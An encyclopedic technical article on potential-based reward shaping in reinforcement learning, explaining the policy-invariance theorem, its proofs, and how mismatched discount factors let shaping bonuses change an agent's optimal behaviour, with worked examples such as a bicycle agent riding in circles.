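# Potential-based reward shaping and the discount factor

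## Rewards, discounting and the purpose of shaping

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds an extra reward to the task's own, hoping that the program will find good behaviour sooner. The designer calculates it from a potential function Φ, which gives each situation a number, usually a guess at how promising the situation is. For a step from situation s to situation s′, the extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later amounts count for less. The theory goes back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). The program's own objective also contains a discount factor, and how safe the technique is depends on how the two factors are related.

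### States, policies and returns

The program that learns is the agent, and the real or simulated world it acts on is its environment. The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, defines an MDP by five parts: a set S of states, which are the situations the agent can be in; a set A of actions; transition probabilities T, which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each such transition; and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

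A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. An agent that follows a policy collects a string of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is their discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The γ in this sum is the task discount. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.29. If the agent could instead have a reward of 8 immediately, that would be the better choice at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the delayed reward is worth 9.70 and waiting is better. The task discount is therefore part of the task's definition, because changing it alone can change which behaviour is best. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, and an endless series of rewards can add up without limit.

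Transitions may be random, so an agent following the same policy can earn different returns on different runs, and the theory therefore uses average returns. The value function V^π(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the average return of an agent that first takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Q^π(s, a) therefore equals the average, over possible next states s′, of the immediate reward R(s, a, s′) plus the discounted value of the next state, γV^π(s′).

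V∗(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s, and Q∗(s, a) is the highest value any policy can achieve after taking action a first in s. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q∗ in every state. If actions tie for the highest Q∗, the task has several optimal policies. In the choice between 8 now and 10 later at γ = 0.9, the two actions have Q∗ of 8 and 7.29, so V∗ is 8 and the optimal policy takes the 8. Only the order of the Q∗ values within a state matters, so adding 100 to both would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

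### Why rare rewards make learning slow

A programmer with full knowledge of T and R could compute Q∗ directly, but a learning agent has to estimate it from experience, which is slow when rewards are rare, or "sparse".

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, shows how slowly an agent can learn when its only feedback is a penalty for falling over. The bicycle was a simulation at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the first and second derivatives of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose a torque for the handlebars, and it could also shift the rider's weight to one side. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Across 40 agents, each fell about 500 times on average before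 it could keep the bicycle upright for 1,000 seconds, at which point the training stopped.

A penalty carries little information. If the agent turns the handlebars slightly to the right and is then penalized, it can't tell whether it should have left them alone or turned them hard to the right. Delay makes this worse. An agent may turn a little one way, then the other, then back again before it falls, and it is very difficult to tell which turns caused the fall and which were helping. Randløv attributes the slow learning partly to the sparse evaluation.

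A beginner learning to balance gets feedback quickly, because falls come early. Learning is harder when the only reward is for reaching a distant goal. If the route takes ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time, an agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. With twenty choices, it succeeds about once in a million. Until the first success, every attempt earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason, based on its experience, to prefer one action to another.

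Learning can remain slow even after the agent first reaches the goal. A simple learning method updates its value estimate for each state using its estimate for the next one. The first arrival at the goal may therefore improve only the estimate for the last state before it, the second arrival the estimate for the state before that, and so on back along the route. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, describes the same effect for an agent that has to balance a pole on a moving cart. If the only reward is a penalty for a crash, all the other states look equivalent until the value of the crash has propagated back to them.

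Designers accept sparse rewards because such rewards are easy to specify. As Randløv points out, the person who trains the agent need not know the right action in any situation, and only has to say which states are good and which to avoid. The agent can therefore find solutions that nobody knew. Her example is the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro began in 1991, which played at close to expert strength by 1995. It handled one opening position differently from the experts, and when analysts compared the two strategies using probability theory, the program's was better. The training took more than a million games, more than a person could play in a lifetime. This was feasible because the program played against itself. A robot that wears out, or a simulator that runs slowly, allows far fewer attempts.

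### Shaping rewards

Shaping is meant to speed up learning, and both the term and the idea come from psychology. An animal rewarded only for a complicated performance may never produce it by chance, and so may never receive a reward. The trainer therefore rewards small steps towards it. In Parr's example, a trainer teaches a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

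A dog trainer changes the rewards all the time, and the treat for merely walking into the closet disappears once the dog does more. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical, or even desirable, with robots and algorithms. The usual approach in reinforcement learning is to fix the bonuses in advance. A shaping reward F(s, a, s′) is a number that the designer adds to the task's own reward on each transition, so that the agent trains on

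R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

while the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the task discount stay as they were. In effect the agent learns a second, altered MDP, and the designer then uses the resulting policy in the original one.

Parr asks that the altered task have the same optimal policy as the original and be easier to solve. Designers tend to think about the second requirement, since they add a bonus to make the task easier. The first is easy to overlook because a bonus for something sensible looks harmless.

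### Bonuses that changed the task

The best-known failure comes from the same Copenhagen group. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments on reaching the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards it but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen quotes their explanation that "[s]uch behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned the bonus on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. The learning algorithm had worked, but the policy it found was good for R′ and useless for R.

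(Parr tells the story with a bonus for balancing. Such a bonus could produce circles too, if turning towards the goal carries a risk of falling, but it is a different mistake from the one that Randløv and Alstrøm reported.)

Klassen illustrates the problem with four places in a row and a goal beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring places earns −1, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route from the first place therefore earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal between those places. A forward move now earns 2, a backward move still earns −1, and the direct route earns 106. But moving forward once and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the agent to where it began, so it can repeat the loop. After 107 loops, the agent has earned more than the direct route would give, and it is still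 at the first place.

Klassen's example has γ = 1. With other task discounts the same bonus gives quite different results, as a short calculation shows for an agent that starts at the first place:

| Task discount γ | Return from riding straight to the goal | Return from going back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.99 | 103.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.999 | 105.7 | 500.8 |
| 1 | 106 | grows without limit |

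When γ is 0.9 or 0.99, the bonus does no harm, because discounting shrinks the value of later loops enough that looping forever is worth less than reaching the goal. At 0.999, looping is worth much more than the goal. The two are equal at about γ = 0.995. A designer who tested this bonus at γ = 0.99 would find nothing wrong with it, but could then ruin the task by raising γ slightly, even with the bonus unchanged.

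The second standard example is a soccer player. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that gets an artificial reward for making contact with the ball, and so might learn to touch it, lose contact and touch it again repeatedly instead of trying to win. In Parr's version, the agent would "vibrate" against the ball without ever trying to score. Neither reports an experiment, so the soccer player is weaker evidence than the bicycle. But it does show that the problem has little to do with distance or direction. The problem can arise whenever the agent can cycle repeatedly through a set of states and the bonuses for each cycle add up to a positive total.

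The designer could try a smaller bonus. Parr allows that careful balancing of the rewards might work, but calls it tricky in practice. It is easy in the row of four places. A loop consists of two moves with a penalty of 1 each, so without discounting, any bonus below 2 makes the loop's total reward negative. But this calculation requires the designer to know the total penalty for every loop. In a task with thousands of states, some of which the agent will reach in ways nobody foresaw, that is close to already knowing the solution. A bonus small enough to make every loop unprofitable may also be too small to guide the agent.

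It seems better to add what the bicycle experiment lacked, a penalty for moving away from the goal. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move and a penalty of 3 for each backward one. Without discounting, the two cancel, and a loop of one forward and one backward move has a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping. At γ = 0.9, the penalty counts as only 2.7 because it comes one step after the bonus, which leaves a gain of 0.3 from the first loop. The task's own penalty for each move outweighs this gain, but in a task without one, the agent would benefit from looping.

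Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form, and asked in general which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its optimal policies. Because of that leftover 0.3, an answer also has to specify how the extra reward should depend on the discount.

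## The invariance theorem and why it fixes the discount

The leftover gain of 0.3 at γ = 0.9 disappears if the designer keeps the penalty of 3 for a step back but reduces the reward for a step forward to 2.7, since 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. If the two places have potentials 0 and 3, the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives both numbers. The forward step gets 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and the backward step gets 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form are safe in every task, and that no others are.

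### The theorem

Take any MDP with reward R and task discount γ, and any bounded potential Φ, meaning one whose values all lie between two fixed limits. Let the shaping reward be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and let the agent train on R′ = R + F, still with discount γ. The theorem's sufficiency half is that every policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R, and vice versa. Its necessity half concerns any F that does not have this form for any Φ. For each such F there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. *Inverse RL*, a set of online lecture notes, states both halves in this way.

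The same γ appears in the agent's objective and in the formula for F. Φ can be any guess, good or bad, as long as it stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still describes the established guarantee as applying to a potential that does not vary with time.

The undiscounted case, γ = 1, needs two extra conditions, which Klassen lists. There must be an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives no further reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1. Without these conditions, the returns could be infinite, and "optimal" would have no clear meaning.

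The sufficiency half of the theorem predates its use in reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a chapter of online notes on stochastic control, traces the formal result to Evan Porteus, who called it the transformation method, and describes the 1999 theorem as re-establishing it and adding a partial converse. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (1975), Porteus looked for ways to convert a decision process with known probabilities and rewards into an equivalent one that might be easier to solve. Ng and colleagues applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

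### Telescoping the discounted sum

The shortest proof of sufficiency adds up the shaping rewards along a path. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + γ³Φ(s₃) − …

Each potential enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives in a state and with a minus sign when it leaves. The two amounts are equal, so they cancel. This is telescoping. After N steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

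γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first part is the boundary term. When γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, it shrinks towards zero as N grows. With potentials no larger than 5 and γ = 0.9, it is below 0.03 after 50 steps. Over an infinite path the shaping rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), and

return under R′ = return under R − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ comes before its first action. Shaping therefore subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every policy's return, and the best policies remain the best. The equation holds for each path, not just on average, so shaping shifts the whole distribution of returns from s₀ by that constant. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same even if it accounts for the risk of a low return as well as the average.

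The cancellation is also where the discount matters. Write γ_s for the factor inside the shaping reward. On step t, the agent's objective multiplies the whole shaping reward by γ^t, so the arrival in the next state contributes γ^t × γ_s × Φ(s_{t+1}). On step t + 1 the departure from that state contributes −γ^{t+1} × Φ(s_{t+1}). Together they make

γ^t (γ_s − γ) Φ(s_{t+1})

This is zero for every potential only if γ_s = γ; otherwise a reward of (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′) remains on every transition. The designer chooses γ_s, but the agent's objective sets γ, the discount on the next step.

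A potential is always bounded when there are finitely many states, but it may not be when there are infinitely many. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives an example whose states are the integers, with endless paths from 0 in both directions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a designer sets Φ to 0 at the start and everywhere on the negative side. On the positive side, Φ rises through 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on, so that every shaping reward equals 1. The potential then grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, and the boundary term approaches 10 instead of 0. An agent that goes in the positive direction collects an extra 10, which can outweigh a real preference for the other direction, so the shaping reward changes the task even though it has the right form and discount.

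### A path and a loop at γ = 0.9

Suppose an agent moves through states A, B and C to a terminal state, where the task ends. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 5, and the potential of the terminal state is 0.

| Step | Shaping reward | Discount weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| C to the terminal state | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 0.81 | −4.05 |
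| Sum | | | 0 |

The weighted sum is −Φ(A), which is 0. The agent maximises this sum, so the path carries no net penalty, even though the three shaping rewards add up to −0.7 without the weights. Because the terminal potential is zero, the −5 on the last step, once discounted, exactly cancels the discounted shaping rewards from the earlier steps, so it does not punish the agent for finishing.

An agent that goes back and forth between A and B receives 1.8 each time it moves to B and −2 each time it returns to A. The −2 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −1.8, and every loop from A adds 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. An agent that starts in B and loops forever gets −2 in total. Going straight from B through C to the end also gives 2.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −2, so the shaping rewards don't favor either path.

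With negative potentials, an agent can receive a positive shaping reward on every step. If Φ is −5 in some state and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that stays there receives 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 per step. If it stays forever, the discounted total is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Moving directly to a terminal state with potential 0 gives the same total, 0 + 5 = 5, in one step, so idling has no advantage over finishing. A shaping reward should therefore be judged by comparing the discounted totals of everything the agent could do from the same state, rather than by whether the individual steps of a loop give positive rewards.

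### The same result from the Bellman equation

The telescoping argument works with whole paths. There is another proof that looks only one step ahead, and it gives the new action values directly. It starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the optimal value of an action to the optimal values in the state that follows:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, placing the subtracted part inside the maximum:

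Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Moving Φ(s′) inside the maximum is legitimate because it is the same for every action a′, so subtracting it lowers all the candidates equally. Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, a Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal action-value function of the shaped task. Klassen sets the proof out in this order, and Parr runs it the other way, from the shaped task back to the original.

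The shaping reward must use the task discount γ for the two Φ(s′) terms to cancel. The Bellman equation multiplies the −Φ(s′) inside the maximum by γ, so only +γΦ(s′) in the shaping reward can cancel it. If the designer omits γ, as Parr says people sometimes do, the shaping reward contains Φ(s′) instead, and the two sides differ by (1 − γ)Φ(s′). That difference depends on the next state, so it may vary with the action.

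When the discounts match, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state. In the earlier choice between a reward of 8 now and 10 three steps later, the action values at γ = 0.9 were 8 and 7.29. A potential of 5 in that state changes them to 3 and 2.29, and a potential of 20 changes them to −12 and −12.71, so the first action is still better by 0.71 in both cases.

### What happens to policies that are not optimal

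The same algebra works for an arbitrary policy π if one replaces the maximum by the action that π takes. For every policy, every state and every action,

Q^π under R′ = Q^π under R − Φ(s)

V^π under R′ = V^π under R − Φ(s)

(Some authors write plus signs here. They have defined the shaping reward with the opposite sign, which makes no difference, since −Φ is a potential too.)

Under potential-based shaping, a policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.5 in the shaped task also falls short by 0.5 in the original one. This is stronger than the theorem's statement about optimal policies, and more useful in practice, because learning agents rarely end up with an exactly optimal policy. An extra reward without this property could preserve the best policy but change the ranking of the others. Suppose three policies are worth 10, 9 and 2 from the start state, and a bonus changes these values to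 10, 3 and 9. An agent that settles for the second-best policy under the bonus then gets the one worth 2 in the original task instead of the one worth 9.

Shaping also leaves advantages unchanged. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average from that state. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both terms, so Φ(s) cancels. *Reward Shaping* makes this point for the optimal policy, whose advantages show how much expected return each wrong action loses.

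Shaping changes the relative difference between policies' values. If the best policy is worth 100 from some state and another is worth 98, the second falls short by 2 per cent. After shaping with Φ = 90 in that state, the values are 10 and 8, and the shortfall is 20 per cent. A rule that stops training when the agent is within 5 per cent of the best possible return could therefore stop at different points with and without shaping. An engineer comparing the return under R′ with the return of an unshaped agent has to add Φ(s₀) back first, or record the task's own reward separately.

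### The potential that would solve the task

The theorem holds for any bounded potential, including useless ones, so it doesn't help in choosing one, but the value shift does. If Φ is the optimal value function V∗, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task becomes V∗(s) − V∗(s) = 0.

Klassen's row of four places, with −1 per move and 100 for reaching the goal, shows how this changes the rewards. Without discounting, the optimal values of the places are 97, 98, 99 and 100. If these values are the potentials and the goal's potential is 0, the first forward move earns a total of −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, and so does the next. The final move earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. A move back from the second place to the first earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. An agent in the shaped task can therefore tell from the immediate reward which moves are mistakes.

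With random transitions and discounting, the same holds on average. The average of R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′) is Q∗(s, a), so the average shaped reward of an action is its advantage, Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), which is zero for the best actions and negative for the others. Parr points out that value iteration therefore converges in one iteration on the shaped task. Value iteration starts with a guess for the value of every state, usually 0, and repeatedly improves all the guesses with the Bellman equation. In this task, 0 is already the correct value for every state.

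Setting Φ = V∗ is an ideal to approximate, since anyone who knew V∗ would not need to train an agent. In one experiment that Klassen describes, Ng and colleagues used a square grid in which every step costs 1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They reasoned that an agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −12.5 for a square ten steps away. They also tried half that potential. Both are crude estimates, but neither changes the optimal policies, because the guarantee does not depend on Φ being accurate. A value function computed with a different discount can therefore also serve as Φ, provided that the γ multiplying Φ(s′) is the one the learning agent uses.

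### Why other extra rewards are not safe everywhere

The abstract of the 1999 paper qualifies the necessity claim: other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". To prove the claim, we take an arbitrary F that is not potential-based and construct an MDP in which adding F to the reward leads to a suboptimal policy. The MDP needs only a single choice between a direct route and a detour.

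Suppose that F depends only on the states s and s′. Let z be a state that the agent never leaves. In state s, one action leads directly to z and another leads to a state m, from which every action leads to z. Let D be the discounted shaping total of the route through m minus that of the direct route. If D were zero for every choice of s and m, F would be potential-based, with the potential of each state equal to minus the discounted shaping total of going directly from there to z. So if F is not potential-based, D is nonzero for some s and m.

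Say D is positive. Now let the task itself pay D/2 for the direct route and nothing for anything else. Without shaping, the direct route is better by D/2. With F added, the detour gains D relative to it and is better by D/2. The agent has only one real decision to make, and F has reversed it. (If D is negative, the task pays for the detour instead. If F depends on the action, it is enough to give the agent two actions that lead to the same place but earn different shaping rewards, and to let the task pay half the difference for the one that F disfavours.)

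Leaving the discount factor out of the shaping reward produces this kind of failure. Let s and z have potential 0 and m have potential 5, with γ = 0.9 and shaping rewards Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The detour through m earns 5 and then −5, for a discounted total of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, while the direct route from s to z earns 0. If the task gives a reward of 0.25 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, the shaped agent takes the detour. With the matched formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the detour earns 4.5 and then −5, for a discounted total of 4.5 − 4.5 = 0, and the agent takes the direct route.

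One might hope that a shaping reward with the wrong discount is secretly the matched shaping reward of some other potential, Ψ. That would require

γ_s Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

for every pair of states. Moving the terms in s′ to one side gives γ_sΦ(s′) − γΨ(s′) = Φ(s) − Ψ(s). The left side depends only on s′ and the right side only on s, so both must equal some constant c. Then Ψ = Φ − c, and substituting this gives (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′) = (1 − γ)c. If the discounts differ, Φ must have the same value in every state. A constant potential gives no guidance, since it adds the same number to every reward. For any potential that could help the agent, then, only γ_s = γ carries the guarantee. A designer who changes the agent's discount from 0.99 to 0.9 can keep Φ, but has to recompute F.

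### Shaping as a discounted gradient

The direct-or-detour construction assumes that the agent might be able to jump from any state to any other. Ng and colleagues' proof has the same limitation, since it applies only when the designer knows nothing about the transitions. Designers usually know more than that. For example, someone who builds a warehouse robot may not know where the shelves will be, but does know that the robot can't jump from one corner to another. If such jumps are impossible, some other kind of shaping reward may be safe.

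Jenner and colleagues showed that, under a mild condition, it is not. They describe partial knowledge by a transition graph, a list of the transitions that might be possible. An environment is compatible with the graph if all its transitions are on the list, even if some listed transitions are impossible in it. For example, for a grid with walls in unknown places, the list contains all moves between neighbouring squares, and each wall makes some of those moves impossible.

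On this graph they define a discounted version of calculus. The gradient of a potential assigns each transition the value γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping reward. The line integral of a reward function along a path is its discounted sum, which is the return. Telescoping is then analogous to the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the integral of a gradient depends only on the discounted potentials at the ends of the path.

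The comparison comes from physics. Gravity is called a conservative force because the work needed to carry a weight uphill against it depends only on the heights of the start and finish, not on the path between them. Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if any two infinite paths from the same state have the same discounted total, and they prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. With discounting, the analogy fails for finite paths, because two paths between the same states are sure to have equal shaping totals only if they are also equally long. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that goes from potential 0 to potential 5 collects 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 in two steps, but only 3.28 in four.

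Their stronger necessity theorem requires the graph to have "distinguishing actions". Whenever a state has two possible successors, there must be two different actions, one that might lead to the first and one that might lead to the second. The agent could then be in a compatible environment where it controls which successor it reaches. Under this condition, potential-based shaping with a bounded Φ is still the only extra reward that preserves the optimal policies in every compatible environment and for every task reward.

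A simple example shows why some such condition is needed. Suppose every run begins with a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two rooms, and the agent can never return to the toss. A bonus for heads need not fit any potential that suits the rest of the environment. It still cannot distort a decision, because shaping rewards do harm only where the agent has a choice, and it has none at the toss.

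A designer can also use the calculus to test a bonus without finding Φ. The test compares the discounted shaping totals along two routes of two steps each, with the same start and end. Jenner and colleagues call the difference the curl, after the quantity in vector calculus that shows whether a field circulates. For matched shaping it is always zero. In the row of places with a bonus of 3 for each forward move, an agent in the second place can go forward and back, for 3 + 0 = 3, or back and forward, for 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The totals differ, so no potential could produce this bonus at γ = 0.9. Adding a penalty of 3 for backward moves changes the totals to 0.3 and −0.3, which still differ. The matched formula with potentials 0, 3 and 6 gives −0.57 for both routes.

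Zero curl everywhere proves that a shaping reward is potential-based only if any two transitions from the same state lead to states that can both reach a common state in one step. Grids with reversible moves satisfy this condition because the agent can always return to the state it just left.

### "Necessary" for a guarantee, not for each task

The necessity theorem implies that an extra reward of another form can change the optimal policy in some environment, but not necessarily in the task at hand. The forward bonus of 3 fails the curl test at γ = 0.9, but it did not change the optimal policy in the row of four places at that discount. It may still do so in environments that the designer has not checked. *Inverse RL* points out that once the transitions and the task reward are fixed, there can be more ways to change the reward without affecting the optimal policy.

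Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is the most familiar of these. Doubling R is the same as adding F = R, which is usually not potential-based, and it never changes which policies are optimal. This does not contradict the theorem, because F here depends on the task's own reward. If one took that same F and added it to a different task, it could easily change the best policy there. (*Inverse RL* lists scaling as a special case of the theorem. It is better to treat it as a separate operation, as the 1999 abstract does.)

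*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of each given task. Using that full set to design a bonus requires knowing something about the task's solution. For example, if the best action in every state beat the alternatives by at least 1, any bonus that shifted action values by less than 0.5 would leave the optimal policy unchanged, but a designer can seldom know that margin before the agent has learned. Matched shaping only requires the designer to know γ.

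## The reward that remains when the discounts differ

A shaping reward with the wrong discount is a matched shaping reward plus the amount that failed to cancel in the telescoping sum. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) separates the two:

γ_sΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is matched shaping, which can't change the optimal policies, so any effect a mismatch has on them comes from the residual reward, (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′). This is an ordinary reward for being in a state. The agent receives it every time it arrives in s′, including by a step that leaves it where it was, and no later step cancels it. In the row of four places, the bonus of 3 for a forward move and the penalty of 3 for a backward one amount to shaping with γ_s = 1 and potentials that rise by 3 per place. The gain of 0.3 from the first loop at γ = 0.9 was the residual reward, (1 − 0.9) × 3.

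*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) uses the same split. Its shaping reward uses the task's original discount, while the learning algorithm uses a smaller one. The paper shows that, up to matched shaping at the smaller discount, this is equivalent to adding (original discount − smaller discount) × Φ(s′) to the reward on each step. The thresholds, bounds and tests below are short derivations from the split, not published results, except where a source is named.

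*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) divides matched shaping differently, into a progress part, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). In its grid worlds, γ is 0.99, and the potential is minus the shortest-path distance to the goal, scaled so that it is −1 at the start. The per-step term then gives the agent 0.01 for each step it spends at the start, even if it only turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. This term cancels the residual reward of the progress part, so a designer who set γ_s to 1 to remove the apparent defect would also lose the policy-invariance guarantee.

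Summing the split over a whole run gives the effect on the value of a policy π:

V^π under R′ = V^π under R − Φ(s) + (γ_s − γ) × E[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The states s₁, s₂ and so on are those the agent visits after s when it follows π. The −Φ(s) is the same for every policy, but the last part depends on the policy because different policies lead through different states. When γ_s is larger than γ and the potentials are positive, the residual reward gives the agent a fraction of the guessed future reward on every step, whether or not that reward ever comes.

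### Stay or exit

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is in state A, which has potential 10. It can stay in A for a task reward of 0, or exit to a terminal state with potential 0 for a task reward of R = 5. It should exit at once, because exiting now is worth 5 and staying forever is worth 0.

With matched shaping, each step in A gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so staying forever gives a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Exiting gives 5 + 0 − 10 = −5. The agent therefore exits, and exiting is still better by 5.

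With γ_s = 1, the agent earns 10 − 10 = 0 for each step in A, so staying forever is worth 0. Exiting still earns −5, so the agent never exits. The residual reward of (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1 per step adds 10 to the value of staying.

A log of the rewards would not make this obvious, since the agent in A receives exactly 0 on every step. It stays there because exiting lowers the potential by 10, and it can postpone that loss. If it waits one step and then exits, its total is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. If it waits ten steps, the total is −1.74, and each further step of delay raises the total again.

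Writing Φ for the potential of A, staying for ever is worth −Φ + (γ_s − γ)Φ/(1 − γ), and exiting is worth R − Φ. The agent therefore exits only if

R > Φ(γ_s − γ)/(1 − γ)

When γ_s equals the agent's discount γ, the right-hand side is 0, which is the correct threshold. When γ_s = 1, the threshold is Φ = 10, so the agent rejects every exit worth less than 10.

If the shaping discount is too small, the error is in the opposite direction. At γ_s = 0.8, each step in A earns 8 − 10 = −2, staying forever is worth −20, and the threshold is −10. The agent will accept a penalty of up to 10 to leave A, even though the unshaped reward for staying is 0.

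| Shaping discount γ_s | Shaping reward per step in A | Value of staying for ever | Value of exiting when R = 5 | Agent exits only if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2 | −20 | −5 | −10 |
| 0.9 (matched) | −1 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 10 |

Even a small error, such as setting γ_s to 0.91, makes the agent refuse any exit worth less than 1. A designer who tested γ_s = 0.8 only on the exit worth 5 would find nothing wrong, because the agent is right to leave in that task and the fault appears only when leaving is a mistake.

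*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on generated reward functions, helps to explain why a positive residual reward is a bad kind of bonus. It contrasts a milestone bonus that the agent receives once with bonuses that it receives on every step. Either can change which behaviour the agent prefers, but per-step bonuses are more directly a problem in tasks that end, because they can favour longer runs. The generated rewards in the paper "do not enforce the discount correction", so the paper does not claim policy invariance for them.

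### Negative potentials reverse the effect

If A has potential −10 instead of 10, the residual rewards in the example change sign. With γ_s = 1, the residual reward is −1 per step, and the agent will accept a loss of up to 10 to leave. With γ_s = 0.8, it refuses exits worth less than 10.

Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Setting γ_s to 1 then penalizes the agent for time spent far from the goal. In a task where the agent should reach the goal quickly, this penalty encourages the right behavior, so designers may not notice that the discounts differ.

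The remaining reward can still change how the policies below the best one rank. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids contains lava, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. With their matched shaping, an agent that walks into the lava gets almost the same discounted total as one that stands at the start until the 324-step limit. With γ_s = 1, the agent that walks into the lava would get 1 more, which is about the value of reaching the goal. The route to the goal would still be the best policy, but an agent that had not yet found it would have good reason to walk into the lava as soon as possible.

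### How large the damage can be

The value formula also limits the damage. Take a continuing task, meaning one without terminal states, and compare two policies from the same starting state. The −Φ(s) cancels. On any later step, the average potentials under the two policies differ by at most max Φ − min Φ, the range of the potential. The discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). So a mismatch changes the gap between the two policies by at most

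|γ_s − γ| (max Φ − min Φ)/(1 − γ)
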